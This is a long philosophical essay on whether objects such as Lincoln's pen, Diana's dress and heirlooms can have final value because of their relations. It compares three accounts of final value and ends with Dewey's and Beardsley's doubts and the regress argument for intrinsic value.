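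Whether the pen has *final* value on this reading depends partly on what "for its own sake" means. Perrine, in *Is It Fitting To Divide Value?*, a review of a 2022 book by Rønnow-Rasmussen, describes one natural meaning. To favour a thing for its own sake is to favour it when one considers it in isolation from everything else. This applies Moore's isolation test to what a person has in mind. Lincoln's pen, considered apart from Lincoln, is no different from the clerk's pen, so on this meaning nothing could have final value because of its history.

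On Rønnow-Rasmussen's less demanding account, someone who favours a thing for its own sake does not favour it as a way of getting something else of value. A curator who cherishes the pen because Lincoln used it can meet that standard, since the curator need not expect it to produce anything. Under the isolation meaning, the pen could not, by definition, be valued for its own sake because of its history, but the curator would still value it differently from a museum ticket.

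### Moving the value to a state of affairs

Zimmerman accepts that something in these examples is valuable but denies that it is the object. He attributes the value to a state of affairs, such as the dress's having belonged to Diana. Diana is part of that state of affairs, though not of the dress, so the dress's relation to her is internal to the state. If the state has final value because of what it contains, that value is intrinsic. The same reasoning applies to the pen and the unaltered forest.

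Kagan had already noticed that someone could accept all his examples and still keep the traditional view in this way. But Moore's restriction would then no longer limit which pens, dresses or forests we may cherish, because any relation that seemed to matter could become part of some state of affairs.

One reason to treat states of affairs as the bearers of value is convenience. Philosophers have well-developed methods for comparing states and adding up their values, but nobody knows how to add the value of a pen to the value of someone's being happy. Another reason is that people prefer states of affairs rather than objects. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange really prefers *having* or *eating* the apple. If being valuable means being worth preferring, and people can prefer only states of affairs, then only states of affairs can be valuable.

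Tucker makes a similar point about ends. Strictly speaking, a shipbuilder's goal is that there be a ship which he has built, not a ship. Tucker also argues that whenever a state seems good only on some condition, we should include the condition in the state. Suppose that the friendship between Linus and Sally is good only if it makes them happy. Then the state that is good as an end is their having a friendship that makes them happy. We should not count the friendship as a second good, because that would count the same value twice.

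Zimmerman argues that final value must be nonderivative. If someone asks why pleasure is good, we may be able to say only that it just is. If someone asks why Lincoln's pen is good, Kagan can say more, because he can mention what Lincoln did with it. Zimmerman concludes that the pen's value derives from something else. This does not yet follow, because "Lincoln used it" gives a feature of the pen and does not by itself refer to a second good thing, any more than "it is pleasant" does. Zimmerman needs a further argument that relational features cannot give a thing nonderivative value.

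Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think that the proposal "appears to put the cart before the horse". If it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable, and not the other way round. They also doubt that anyone can say which state of affairs is supposed to have the value. It might be that the dress exists, or that it continues to exist. Or perhaps neither is good, and it would only be bad if someone deliberately destroyed it. We can think that people should take care of the dress without thinking that it makes the world better. Kagan, by contrast, thinks the pen makes the world richer.

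Ingmar Persson avoids the complaint about the cart and the horse by proposing that the valuable state is that the dress has the property of having belonged to Diana, rather than that it exists. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this is a strange thing to value. A more definite problem is that if somebody burned Lincoln's pen tomorrow, it would still be true that Lincoln had signed the Proclamation with it. If all the value lay in that fact, the fire would destroy nothing of value. So the valuable state has to include the pen's present existence, and we must ask again whether its existence is good only because the pen is.

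Their most important reply is that people do more in response to value than prefer one state to another or try to bring a state about. They also love, admire, respect, cherish and protect things, and many of these attitudes are directed at objects or persons. Elizabeth Anderson gives the example of someone who loves a gravely ill person and may best express that love by wishing that the person die quickly and without pain. So loving someone is different from wanting a state in which that person exists. In later work Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add that we can respect Ann for her courage, but it sounds odd to say that we respect the particular instance of courage. If being valuable means meriting some such attitude, and different values merit different attitudes, then the dress can be valuable because it merits cherishing, whatever we ought to prefer.

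Zimmerman replies that we can direct many of these attitudes at states and actions too, since we admire what John does as well as John. He adds that Diana's dress might merit cherishing for the sake of the state of affairs, even if the state itself merits a different attitude. Jonas Olson defends a related view, that an object's value always comes from a particular instance of one of its properties, such as a person's courage. This view doesn't imply that the object and the property instance merit the same responses.

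The appeal to cherishing and respect shows that we cannot translate every claim about a valuable object into a claim about what to prefer. It does not by itself show that anyone should cherish the dress *for its own sake*, because people can also cherish things for the sake of something else, as with Rudolph's wedding ring in Langton's discussion. But Zimmerman's answer oddly implies that a curator who cherishes the pen with no thought of any further good still values it for the sake of a state of affairs.

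Tucker sides with Zimmerman about intrinsic value, but he thinks that love can be rational and that respect is ultimately for persons, not states of affairs. He accepts that particular things can have final value, if that means meriting a positive attitude without deriving their value from anything else. He denies only that they can be *ends*, in the sense of goals. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen agree, and regard "value as an end" as a misleading name for the kind of value the dress has.

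### Grounds and conditions

Jonathan Dancy distinguishes the *grounds* of a thing's value, which are the features that make it good, from the *conditions*, which are whatever else has to be true for those features to make it good. In his example of a joke, the wit is the ground and the target's presence is a condition. Similarly, a struck match needs oxygen to light, but the friction is what lights it.

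A third possibility is that the pen's own features make it valuable, and its history only enables them to do so. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen report that Dancy is willing to call a value intrinsic if all its grounds are intrinsic, even though the value may change when something else in the world changes. On this usage, unlike Moore's, the two pens from the same box could differ in intrinsic value.

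Olson has defended a similar view about pleasure. If John is pleased at Mary's pain, Moore would say that John's pleasure keeps its usual value and that the larger whole is bad. Olson finds it more plausible that the pleasure itself, though ordinarily good, stops being good in that setting. On this view, pleasantness makes pleasure good on the condition that the pleasure is not malicious.

The pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation seems to be valuable because of its history, with intrinsic features such as its nib and wood hardly mattering. If Lincoln had signed with a goose quill, museums would now keep the quill for the same reasons and with the same care, and nobody would miss the pen. Changing only the history, so that Lincoln picked up the other pen in the box, would make that other pen the valuable one.

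The distinction between a condition of value and its ground is more convincing for beautiful tools such as Korsgaard's frying pans, whose usefulness may be only a condition of their value. For the forest, the absence of human interference could be either. Someone might value the forest for its great age and the variety of its plants, provided that people did not arrange them, or might value it precisely because people have left it alone. A good test is whether the person would value a dull, treeless plain just as much if it were equally untouched. If so, they are treating the absence of human interference as the ground.

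### Tucker's argument about the pen, the dress and the coat

Tucker argues that Kagan's pen, Diana's dress and Korsgaard's coat cannot have final value on any account that philosophers on that side of the debate have given, whether final value is nonderivative value, value that makes it fitting to care about a thing for its own sake, or a direct contribution to the value of the world. He presents the case against the pen as a short chain:

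1. If the pen has final value, that is because it was instrumentally valuable.
2. It was instrumentally valuable because something else was valuable, namely what it helped to bring about.
3. If one thing is so because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first is so because of the third.
4. So if the pen has final value, that is because something else is valuable.

If a thing has value because something else is valuable, its value is derivative, so the pen's value cannot be final. Neither can the coat's, since Korsgaard says that nobody would care about coats if people did not get cold. The dress needs a separate argument, because nobody claims that it was useful. Tucker asks us to imagine that Diana had been a villain. That would surely affect the dress's value, so its value must depend on the value of her life.

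One might reply that the pen's value is not *entirely* due to the value of something else, so it is final. Tucker answers that this standard would count too many values as final. A knife's instrumental value also depends partly on the knife's own sharpness, and nobody thinks this makes that value final.

A better reply rejects the first step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways in which a thing's usefulness might make it good. Its value might merely reflect the value of what it leads to, or being a means might give it a value of its own, whatever the value of the result. On the second view, the pen is worth cherishing because of the part it played, which is a historical fact, and not because the value of emancipation has passed into it. A defender could add that the goodness of emancipation is a condition without which the pen's history would not make it valuable.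 Kagan mentions the pen's instrumental *role*, but he also says that its final value might depend completely on its instrumental *value*. He would have to give up the second claim to make this reply. Tucker could still object that a condition is also part of the explanation, since he counts anything that even partly explains a thing's value. The dispute would then be about whether a condition is part of what makes a thing good.

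The gun from Verdun suggests that defenders are right to make this distinction. Verdun was one of the longest and bloodiest battles of the First World War, but terrible events can be important. If the gun is worth keeping, its value comes from the importance of the battle, not from the goodness of what the gun was used for.

The argument is also weaker against Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's actual account, which concerns fitting attitudes. To make it work, Tucker has to say that it is fitting to care about a thing for its own sake only if the reason is not that it is fitting to care about something else. That seems too strict. Imagine a woman who pulls a drowning child from a river. It is fitting to admire her, partly because the child's life is worth caring about. On Tucker's definition, nobody could admire her for her own sake. But the admiration is directed at her, not the child, even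 though the child is part of the reason it is fitting. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say that the final value of such things "comes from the importance of another thing", so they never agreed that final value must be nonderivative in Tucker's sense.

Rønnow-Rasmussen's more recent book gives Tucker some support. Perrine quotes him as saying that a final favouring attitude does not depend on some other favouring. If a fan would throw out the dress once they stopped admiring Diana, their attitude to the dress seems to depend on their admiration for her. Rønnow-Rasmussen could answer that this admiration only causes the fan to cherish the dress, as he and Rabinowicz said in 1999 about the wish for a connection with her. But he would then need to explain how this kind of dependence differs from the kind he rules out.

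Tucker thinks the examples seemed convincing because those who offered them made two mistakes. They inferred that a thing must have final value if it is not a mere means, and they moved too easily from what people value to what is valuable. He says the pen, the dress and the coat actually have sentimental value, which a thing has *for* a particular person because of its power to stir that person's feelings. Lincoln's pen seems to have more than sentimental value only because so many people have feelings about Lincoln.

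This account is plausible for the dress, at least for people who are not historians, but less plausible for the pen. Bradford contrasts a child's drawing on the refrigerator door, which the parents have special reasons to preserve, with a Shakespeare folio, which everyone has a reason to preserve. Someone who felt nothing about Lincoln would still be wrong to use the pen for firewood, and the obvious explanation is that the pen deserves better. Tucker could reply that burning it would wrong the people who care about it. To separate the two explanations, we would have to imagine that everybody had stopped caring about the pen, and people disagree about whether it would still matter.

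Even if Tucker is right about all three objects, he has not shown that final value is never extrinsic. The claim he opposes is only that *some* final value is extrinsic, so a single good example would be enough to establish it. He concedes in a footnote that it is unclear how his argument could apply to O'Neill's untouched forest, and that it may not apply to some of Kagan's examples either. He is confident that there is another way to deal with these cases but does not give one.

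### The price of each view

If the pen itself has final value because of its history, then two exactly similar objects can differ in final value, and one thing's importance can explain another thing's final value. This makes final value less basic than it seemed when philosophers described it as the end point of explanations of value. Anyone who holds this view also needs a way to compare the value of objects with the value of states of affairs, because a museum with money for only one must choose between restoring the pen and running a programme for schoolchildren.

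Those who attribute all final value to states of affairs avoid that problem, but they have to say which state matters in each case. Their view also implies that people who cherish a pen or a forest are mistaken about what they ultimately value. Those who treat an object's history as only a condition of its value must find something in the pen's nib and wood that could make it worth cherishing, and they must still give up Moore's claim that exactly similar things have the same intrinsic value.

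Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen doubt that it matters much whether a value is intrinsic. Many of an object's intrinsic properties are accidental, like the colour of a ship, and they see no reason why value based on those properties should be more important than value based on the ship's history. Tucker answers that we always choose between states of affairs that we could bring about, so we need to know how good those states are. This is a good reason to care about the value of states, but it does not show that objects have no final value. Someone deciding whether to save the pen from a fire may first need to know whether the pen is worth saving.

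## What counts as final and what counts as merely instrumental

The dispute about Lincoln's pen depends partly on what "final value" means. Like most philosophers, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen explain it both as value "as an end" and as value "for its own sake". But philosophers have understood these phrases in at least three ways, and whether ordinary things like a medical test result or a grandmother's watch have final value depends on which is meant. Some valuable things also seem to be neither ends nor instruments.

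### Three accounts of final value

Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, sets out three accounts of final value. The simplest defines final value as value that isn't instrumental. For example, Linus's pleasure in snuggling under his blanket on a cold day has final value because it is good and its goodness doesn't come only from what it leads to. Some defenders of this account also exclude from final value the value a thing has as a part of something else.

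Tucker thinks the account still includes far too much. Sentimental value, the value of a sign, and the goodness of a good tennis player are all non-instrumental. We could exclude them all, but then we would have to understand every other kind of value before we could say what final value is.

Another account takes "end" literally, to mean a goal, and holds that people can aim only at states of affairs. The shipbuilder's real goal, for example, is that there be a ship he has built. If someone told us that Lucy was her goal, we would assume that she wanted to talk to Lucy or learn from her. If she denied wanting anything like that, we wouldn't know what she meant. Kant called persons "ends in themselves", but Tucker suggests that Kant may have meant only that we must not use people merely as means. On this account, no person or object has final value. The account also makes final value the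 same as intrinsic value, because we can include any outside condition on a state's goodness in a larger state.

Tucker thinks the best of the three accounts is that a thing has final value if its value does not derive from the value of something else. This account may need adjusting for wholes that are good because their parts are good, such as a holiday full of enjoyable days. Tucker suggests that we could still count a thing's value as nonderivative if it derives only from the value of the thing's own parts.

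Lucy and a medical test show how the accounts differ. Lucy's worth isn't instrumental, and Kantians think it doesn't derive from the value of anything else, but she can't be a goal. A test result showing that a patient is healthy is not a means to the patient's health, so its value is non-instrumental, but that value derives entirely from the value of being healthy.

Tucker argues that even if persons and objects can have nonderivative value, the value of states of affairs matters more, partly because it explains instrumental value. Having money, for example, is good because of the happiness it may bring. He doubts that anyone needs to rank pens or coats as we rank lives and worlds. He allows that the value of persons may be an important moral concern, but denies that it belongs to the theory of value. Even if he is right about the limits of that theory, the goal account does not easily describe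 what people care about, since they mostly name other people, places and things.

### Signs, opportunities and parts

Some extrinsic value is not instrumental, though many philosophers write as if all of it were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a medical test result, which is good because it indicates good health, not because it produces it. The result can also be an instrument for finding out about the patient's health, as a miner's canary is for finding out about the air, but its being good news doesn't depend on that use. It would still be a good result if the laboratory lost the report before anyone read it.

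In another of the entry's examples, you spend a year abroad and let a struggling artist use your home. He wastes the year, and nothing good comes of it. Lending him the house still seems to have been good because it gave him an opportunity. The *Mona Lisa* may be valuable in a similar way. If appreciating its beauty would be good in itself, the painting has value for that reason, even if nobody ever appreciates it. The philosopher C. I. Lewis called this "inherent value", a confusing name for a kind of extrinsic value.

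A part can get its value from a whole, as sugar does from the cake it goes into, but a whole can also get its value from its parts. Perrine (2023), in *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value*, gives the example of visiting relatives. If the visit is good for its own sake, that is only because of other good things, such as the interactions people have during it. Perrine calls this "non-basic" final value. It resembles instrumental value, since in both cases we explain a thing's value by mentioning other valuable things. But the interactions are parts of the visit, not effects of it, and it is appropriate to value the visit for its own sake.

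If only pleasure could have final value, even a very pleasant evening with friends would have none, because it also contains wine and card games. To avoid this result, hedonists can say that the pleasure has basic final value and that the evening has final value because of the pleasure. They must then avoid counting the same pleasure more than once. Suppose the pleasure is worth 10 units and the wine and cards are worth nothing by themselves. The pleasure and the wine together are also worth 10, as are the pleasure and the cards together. Adding up the values of all these parts would give 30 for an evening that is worth 10.

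### Heirlooms

Tenen points out that people value heirlooms, such as a grandmother's watch, conditionally, because an heirloom must have the right connection with a relative. They also value them derivatively, because their reason for valuing the object comes from how much the relative matters to them. Yet people cherish heirlooms, but rarely cherish a digital photograph that reminds them of the same person. Several philosophers conclude that people value heirlooms partly for their own sakes, though others, including Zimmerman, disagree.

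Tenen wants to distinguish valuing a thing for its own sake from valuing it for the sake of something else without settling this dispute in advance. He finds that strong emotion and refusing a substitute are both unreliable signs of valuing a thing for its own sake. A driver can be furious with a car that breaks down just after a repair, even with another car at home. Tenen also imagines that Candace, while moving house, loses her partner's ring, which was a gift from the partner's grandmother. Candace cares about the ring only because it brings her partner joy, but no other ring will do, because no other ring provides that connection with the past. Conversely, someone can value hearing a song on the radio for its own sake and be just as happy to hear it again a few minutes later.

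Tenen proposes looking at people's reasons. Someone who values one thing for the sake of another wants the first to contribute to the second, either by helping to cause it or by being part of it, and treats this desire as a reason to get, use or protect the first. If the man keeps the watch so that it will remind him of his grandmother, he values it for the sake of remembering her. If he keeps it because it was hers, and not so that it will contribute to anything, he values it for its own sake, though he may well value it in both ways.

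On this account, wanting to use a thing, or judging that it would be useful, is not enough to value it instrumentally. A window shopper might love to use an expensive product but have no thought of buying it. A student who knows she should study in the library, but wants only to go to a party, does not value the library for the sake of her exam. However, people can value things they have never thought about, such as the wiring in their refrigerator. They plan to go on using the refrigerator, so they would want to repair the wiring if they learned it was faulty.

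The proposal doesn't settle the case of the watch as clearly as it first seems to. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, says that mementos and other symbols connect us to people we care about, and that we value this connection in its own right. If the watch is part of the connection, then according to Tenen, a man who wants it to play that part values it for the sake of something else. If the connection is just the fact that the watch was hers, he values the watch itself because of its history. The two descriptions are so close that he may not know which fits him.

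### For whose sake?

Chappell mainly argues that a memento can have final value without being what he calls an "ultimate concern". If we keep a grandmother's watch for anybody's sake, it is for our own or perhaps for hers, since the watch has no interests. But we can help a person, such as Lucy, because it is good for her.

The word "sake" has two uses that are easy to confuse. To value something "for its own sake" usually means only that one does not value it for the sake of something further. Tenen notes that people value pleasures in this way, although a pleasure has no well-being to promote. But when Candace searches for the ring for her partner's sake, her partner is the person she hopes to benefit. Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses a related proposal, on which a thing is valuable *for* someone if there is a reason to favour it for that person's sake, and he warns that "sake" can be either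 evaluative or purely descriptive.

Some consequentialists would answer Chappell's question by saying that we should make people better off for the sake of making the world better, so even Lucy is not an ultimate concern. They can still say that her happiness has final value. Kantians would object that this treats Lucy as a place where good things happen. Even if both sides agreed about which things are merely means, they would still disagree about this.

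Chappell also argues that we don't need to distinguish final value from a thing's contribution to the value of the world. Suppose that average welfare is what matters, and that we add someone with a welfare of 4 to a population in which everyone has 10. The new life is worth living, but it lowers the average. For Chappell, the life is good because of what it is like and bad because it falls below the average, and neither judgment depends on its usefulness. So a thing can have final value in one respect and final disvalue in another.

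### What makes a means valuable

Following Rønnow-Rasmussen, Baard's *The Goodness of Means* (2019) distinguishes a weak from a strong sense of "instrumental value". In the weak sense, which is Moore's, a thing has instrumental value simply if it leads to something with final value. A bus ride to the hospital could therefore have instrumental value without having any value itself. In the strong sense, the means must also have value itself, though only because of what it leads to.

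The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why someone might doubt that the bus ride has any value. A chain of means adds no value to the world beyond that of what it leads to. If the patient could get equally good treatment at home, the world would be no worse without the ride. The entry still keeps the term "extrinsic value" because people call such things good and are not wrong to do so.

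A thing can be effective without having instrumental value. A thumbscrew may work perfectly, but if nothing worthwhile comes of using it, it is not valuable as a means in Baard's sense. The philosopher G. H. von Wright instead used "instrumental goodness" to mean how well a thing serves its purpose. In his sense, the thumbscrew could be a good one, and people could be right or wrong about that, just as they can be about which of two knives cuts more smoothly.

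A means can also have both good and bad effects. Suppose a drug cures an infection but causes terrible nausea. Some philosophers would call taking it both instrumentally good and bad. Others would call it instrumentally good only if its effects are good on the whole.

Even then, we have to be careful not to count an effect twice. Perrine imagines that George drinks his favourite beer after a hard day. Three different states of affairs result: he experiences some pleasure, he experiences some pleasure in his beer, and he experiences a great deal of pleasure in his beer. All three describe the same pleasure, so if we counted each of them separately, we would greatly overstate the drink's value.

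Moore's definition also leaves out prevention. An aspirin can stop a headache without causing anything good in itself, yet taking it seems instrumentally good. The Encyclopedia entry gives a more extreme case, in which the aspirin prevents the pain from ever starting and nothing else good or bad in itself ever happens. Taking it might still be instrumentally good, even though nothing in that world has final value or disvalue. But we could explain why it was good only by mentioning that the pain would have been bad.

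### Can instrumental value be intrinsic?

Penicillin was valuable before anyone used it, so instrumental value may depend on what a thing *can* do rather than what it actually does. Dorsey (2012), in *Can instrumental value be intrinsic?*, builds on this sort of idea by analysing instrumental value in terms of dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile, for example, because it would break if dropped, even if nobody ever drops it.

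The fragility of a glass seems to depend on its structure, so we can think of it as an intrinsic property. If an aspirin's instrumental value is its disposition to relieve pain, and this disposition depends only on the tablet's chemistry, then its instrumental value may be intrinsic too. The same would not be true of a key, which would lose its power to open a particular door if the owner changed the lock. Dorsey claims only that instrumental value is intrinsic in certain circumstances.

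If an aspirin had intrinsic value and were still a mere means, then, as Dorsey argues, we could not use intrinsic value to tell ends from means. That would be a problem for Moore's identification of final value with intrinsic value. The aspirin would also be an exception to the common assumption that all intrinsic values are final.

Moore could reply that his definition is stricter than this. It requires a thing to keep its intrinsic value even under different laws of nature, and under those laws aspirin might not relieve pain. The tablet also seems to fail his isolation test.

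People who define intrinsic value less strictly need another reason to exclude the aspirin. They could say that its value depends on how bad pain is, which is a fact about pain and not about the aspirin. But then they are excluding the aspirin because its value derives from something else. This is the nonderivative account of final value, and it doesn't require final value to be intrinsic.

### Valuing a thing because it is useful

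Korsgaard contrasted final value with instrumental value, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that her own argument may undermine this contrast. If final value can depend on a thing's relations, it might sometimes depend on the thing's being a means to something, as in one defence of the claim that Lincoln's pen has final value. Some instrumental value would then be final. For example, a racing bicycle's instrumental value would be final if being a means to winning gave the bicycle a value of its own, regardless of what winning was worth.

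Tenen describes a cyclist who wants a bicycle for winning races but also admires its sleek, aerodynamic design. The features that make it fast are the ones she finds beautiful. Philosophers of art call this "functional beauty". Kagan's *Rethinking intrinsic value* (1998) gives Lincoln's pen as an example of this kind and, according to Baard, also mentions a skill that is worth having for its own sake partly because it is useful.

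Skills that serve bad ends are a useful test. Many people admire a safecracker's ability to open locks even if they think nothing good comes of burglary, so their admiration can't depend on the value of the result. But it apparently matters that the skill works, and not only that it takes patience and delicacy. The same delicate movements would seem much less admirable on a lock that they could never open.

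It might still matter only as a condition, not as what makes the skill admirable. *A forgotten distinction in value theory* (2024) argues that the whole debate has suffered from failing to separate different ways value can depend on other properties.

The Encyclopedia's suggestion makes sense only on some accounts of final value. If final value is defined as non-instrumental value, value that rests on usefulness can't be final. The nonderivative account allows such value to be final, provided that it doesn't come from the value of the result. On that account, the bicycle could be worth admiring because it is so good for racing, even if racing has no value.

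### What "merely" adds

People value a thing *merely* instrumentally when they value it only as a means. A cook may want sharp knives for chopping vegetables and also love them as objects. She then values the knives instrumentally, but not merely instrumentally. So we cannot show that something is merely instrumental by showing that it is useful, or even that someone values it for its usefulness.

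If the cook would still want the knives when they no longer cut, she does not value them merely as means. But if she would not want them, she may value them merely as means, or she may value them for their own sake on the condition that they are useful, as Korsgaard said of mink coats and enamelled frying pans.

Something valuable only as a means can still be important and hard to replace, although "merely" can also suggest otherwise. In Baard's example, only one natural area in the world allows people to experience sublime beauty. Even if the area is valuable only as a means to that experience, we have as much reason to protect it as we have to care about the experience. If countless other places would do equally well, we could be careless with any one of them. Baard also sometimes uses "merely instrumental" for causes that lead to nothing of final value and so have no instrumental value.

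People can come to desire for its own sake something they first wanted only as a means. Mill says in *Utilitarianism* that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". People want it for what it buys, come to associate it with those things, and end up desiring it for itself. Psychologists have since studied this kind of change in experiments. Mill thinks the same can happen with virtue. People do not originally want it as an end, but those who love it disinterestedly come to desire it as part of their happiness.

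Mill needs to claim that things like virtue and money can be parts of happiness because he holds that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. If virtue were separate from happiness, people who desired it for itself would be counterexamples. One objection is that the coins in a miser's chest are not literally part of his feelings. Mill is easier to defend if he means that *having* money, or *being* virtuous, can become part of what a person's happiness consists in.

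On that reading, virtue is part of happiness in a different way from how sugar is part of a cake. The baker cares about the sugar only as an ingredient, whereas Mill says that the parts of happiness are "desired and desirable in and for themselves". Someone who values honesty as part of living well may therefore value it for its own sake. A definition of final value that excludes whatever people value as a part would be right to exclude the sugar but wrong to exclude honesty.

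Mill's story explains how people come to desire things, but it doesn't show that they are right to. The miser and the virtuous person have both come to love what was once only a means. Mill thinks we should encourage the love of virtue because it makes people a benefit to others, while the love of money often makes them harmful. This is an instrumental reason for wanting people to love virtue for its own sake. Someone who was honest only for the benefits might lie whenever lying benefited them more. The good effects of valuing honesty for its own sake are a reason to want people to value it that way, but they are not what an honest person values in honesty.

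### Eight examples

This table applies the three accounts Tucker distinguishes to the value things have, whether or not anyone values them correctly. It assumes the non-instrumental account also excludes the value a thing has only as an ingredient of something else.

| Example | Final value as non-instrumental value | Final value as value as a goal | Final value as nonderivative value |
|---|---|---|---|
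| Linus's pleasure under his blanket | Final | Final | Final |
| Taking an aspirin for a headache | Not final | Not final | Not final |
| Sugar in a cake | Not final | Not final | Not final |
| A test result that shows good health | Final | Not final, because the goal is health | Not final |
| A pleasant evening with friends | Final | Final | Final, if value that comes from a thing's own parts counts |
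| Lucy | Final | Not final, because a person can't be a goal | Final, according to Kantians |
| A grandmother's watch | Final | Not final, because an object can't be a goal | Disputed, because its value depends on how much she matters |
| A racing bicycle, as something admirable for its usefulness | Not final | Not final, because an object can't be a goal | Final, if its usefulness gives it a value of its own |

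## Doubts that anything is valued without a further reason

All three accounts of final value would be pointless if nothing had it. John Dewey (1859–1952), the American pragmatist, thought it a mistake to treat any end as fixed. Monroe Beardsley took up Dewey's theme in 1965 and argued that all value is extrinsic. Peter Geach and Judith Jarvis Thomson objected to the idea that a thing can be simply good, rather than good in some particular way.

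### Dewey on means and ends

Dewey set out his view in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) and several other works. He distinguished prizing a thing from appraising it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains. To prize something is to like it or be drawn to it, often without any thought. To appraise it is to ask whether one ought to value it, given what it takes to get it and what it leads to. A child who shouts "goody!" at an ice cream is prizing it, while a woman who knows that ice cream gives her a stomach ache is appraising it when she wonders whether to switch to a lactose-free kind.

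Dewey used the term "end-in-view" for the result a person has in mind when acting. He thought that people acquire such ends by noticing what their actions bring about. A newborn baby cries from hunger without any purpose. It has an end only after it notices that crying brings food and can cry in order to be fed.

Dewey also thought that people revise their ends as they learn what the means would involve. Suppose a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. She considers jumping across or building a bridge, but the only log long enough is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and a fall could injure her badly. She decides that the lake isn't so attractive after all. Reaching the lake would also have had further effects, which she might discover if she saw a hungry-looking bear on the far side. Every end has such effects once reached, and Dewey thought it irrational to settle on an end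 before considering both what it would take to reach it and what would follow.

An obvious objection is that the woman did have a fixed end, to avoid injury. Dewey accepted that deliberation has to stop somewhere, at what he called "the brute act of holding something dear". But he thought that whatever someone holds dear on one occasion is open to question on another. He also didn't think that people simply apply priorities they already have. A man who usually wants his suits cheap and durable, and cares little about style, may need one for a job interview. He might give style more weight because he has to make an impression, or give durability less because he will wear the suit only once. He can't infer the right weights from his past purchases, and by the end he may like stylish clothes more than before.

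These examples are good evidence that people revise their ends, but an end that someone can revise need not be a means. A climber who gives up mountains after a bad fall may have loved climbing for its own sake but decided that the risk was too great. An end can also have effects, since a thing can be worth having both for itself and for what it leads to.

Dewey (1964) also claims that an end-in-view is itself a means, because a man's idea of the house he wants to build guides his building. The idea is a means, but the man wants the house, and the usefulness of his idea doesn't make the house a means to anything.

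Dewey's disagreement with Moore is more serious. Dewey denied that anything has value regardless of context, so he rejected Moore's intrinsic value, which stays the same in all circumstances. He held that a value judgment is correct if acting on it solves the problem that prompted it. Final value that depends on a thing's circumstances, as in Korsgaard's examples, is much easier to reconcile with his view.

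Attitudes that seem bad in themselves are a harder case for Dewey. Most people would say that enjoying another person's suffering is despicable even if it does no harm. Dewey agreed that a sympathetic person despises it without first checking its effects, but he thought the only sensible way to *judge* such an attitude is by its typical result, which is cruelty. He added that despising it is worthwhile because it discourages the trait. But like Mill's reason for encouraging the love of virtue, this doesn't explain what a sympathetic person finds despicable in such enjoyment.

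### The regress argument

The standard objection to Dewey is that something must be good as an end, or there would be nothing to make the means good. This is the argument behind the chain of "why" questions, and it has five steps:

1. Some things are good only because something else is good.
2. The goodness of each such thing comes from the goodness of the next thing in a chain.
3. The chain must end, circle back on itself, or go on forever.
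4. It can't circle back or go on forever, because then nothing in it would have any goodness to pass along.
5. So the chain ends in something whose goodness does not come from the goodness of anything else.

Beardsley rejected the argument. Conee (1980), in *Pleasure and intrinsic goodness*, his doctoral dissertation, examines Beardsley's objections in an appendix. Two years later he published an article under the appendix's title, *Instrumental value without intrinsic value?*

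One quick way to defend the regress argument is to define "instrumentally valuable" as "conducive to something that has intrinsic value". It follows trivially that nothing has instrumental value unless something has intrinsic value. Beardsley preferred to define the term as conducive to something that has value of any kind. On his definition, one can say without contradiction that some things have instrumental value but nothing has intrinsic value. He inferred that the argument can't be a purely formal proof. Conee replies that it doesn't need to be one, since "red is a colour" is obviously true even though it isn't clear that it follows from definitions either.

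### Could we know that a thing has intrinsic value?

Beardsley also considered the argument that we must know that some things are intrinsically valuable, because we know that some things are instrumentally valuable and couldn't know this otherwise. He answered with the example of good health. We can see that healthy people get on with their pursuits, and that people in poor health face more difficulties and are less able to deal with them. We can learn this without first deciding what is good in itself.

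Conee thinks the example shows less than Beardsley supposed. The evidence shows that health helps people, including swindlers, get what they seek, but not that what they seek is good. If "instrumentally valuable" means only "generally effective for getting what people seek", Beardsley is right that we can recognise instrumental value without knowing of anything intrinsically good. But the regress argument is about means that are *good* because they lead to something good.

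Beardsley also claimed that the concept of intrinsic value is "inapplicable". He argued that even if something had such value, we could never know it, so its value could play no part in our reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this goes too far, because something might have intrinsic value even if we could not know that it did. And even if nothing has intrinsic value, the concept is still legitimate if something could have it.

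That reply preserves the concept but concedes most of what Beardsley wanted, since a value that nobody could detect wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. It would be better to question his claim about knowledge. Someone with a violent toothache seems to know that the pain is bad without first finding out what it will lead to. This may be a mistake, but Beardsley needs to show that it is, and pointing out that pain also has bad effects doesn't show it.

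### Endless chains

Two other philosophers, Paul Taylor and Gilbert Harman, rejected the fourth step of the regress argument. In 1961 Taylor described a world whose inhabitants judged everything good only as a means to something else, or as part of something that was itself a means. These practical people knew how to get things done but, in Taylor's words, "had no reason for getting one thing done rather than another". In 1967 Harman denied that there is any inconsistency in an endless series in which each thing is desirable only because the next one is.

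As Conee points out, the fact that these people *judge* things to be good as means doesn't show that the things are good. Taylor's description suggests that they aren't. If the inhabitants have no reason to do one thing rather than another, it is hard to see what value their means could have.

Conee thinks the dispute lasted because philosophers used "instrumental value" for several things. In one ordinary sense, a thing has instrumental value if it leads to something good on the whole. Preventing something bad is enough for this, as when an aspirin stops a headache from starting, so instrumental value in this sense doesn't require anything intrinsically good. This refutes the usual version of the regress argument. But it doesn't support Beardsley's claim that all value is extrinsic, because we would then have to ask whether the pain would have been bad in itself.

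Conee therefore sets prevention aside and asks about means that make things positively good, not just less bad. He thinks the regress argument succeeds for these means, and he supports it by arguing that when we count the value of an effect, we have already counted any value its cause gets from it. Suppose that planting leads to a harvest, the harvest leads to a feast, and the feast leads to enjoyment worth 10 units, and that nothing else matters. Even if we credit the planting, the harvest and the feast with 10 units each, the whole sequence is worth 10, not 40, because the same enjoyment accounts for all of it.

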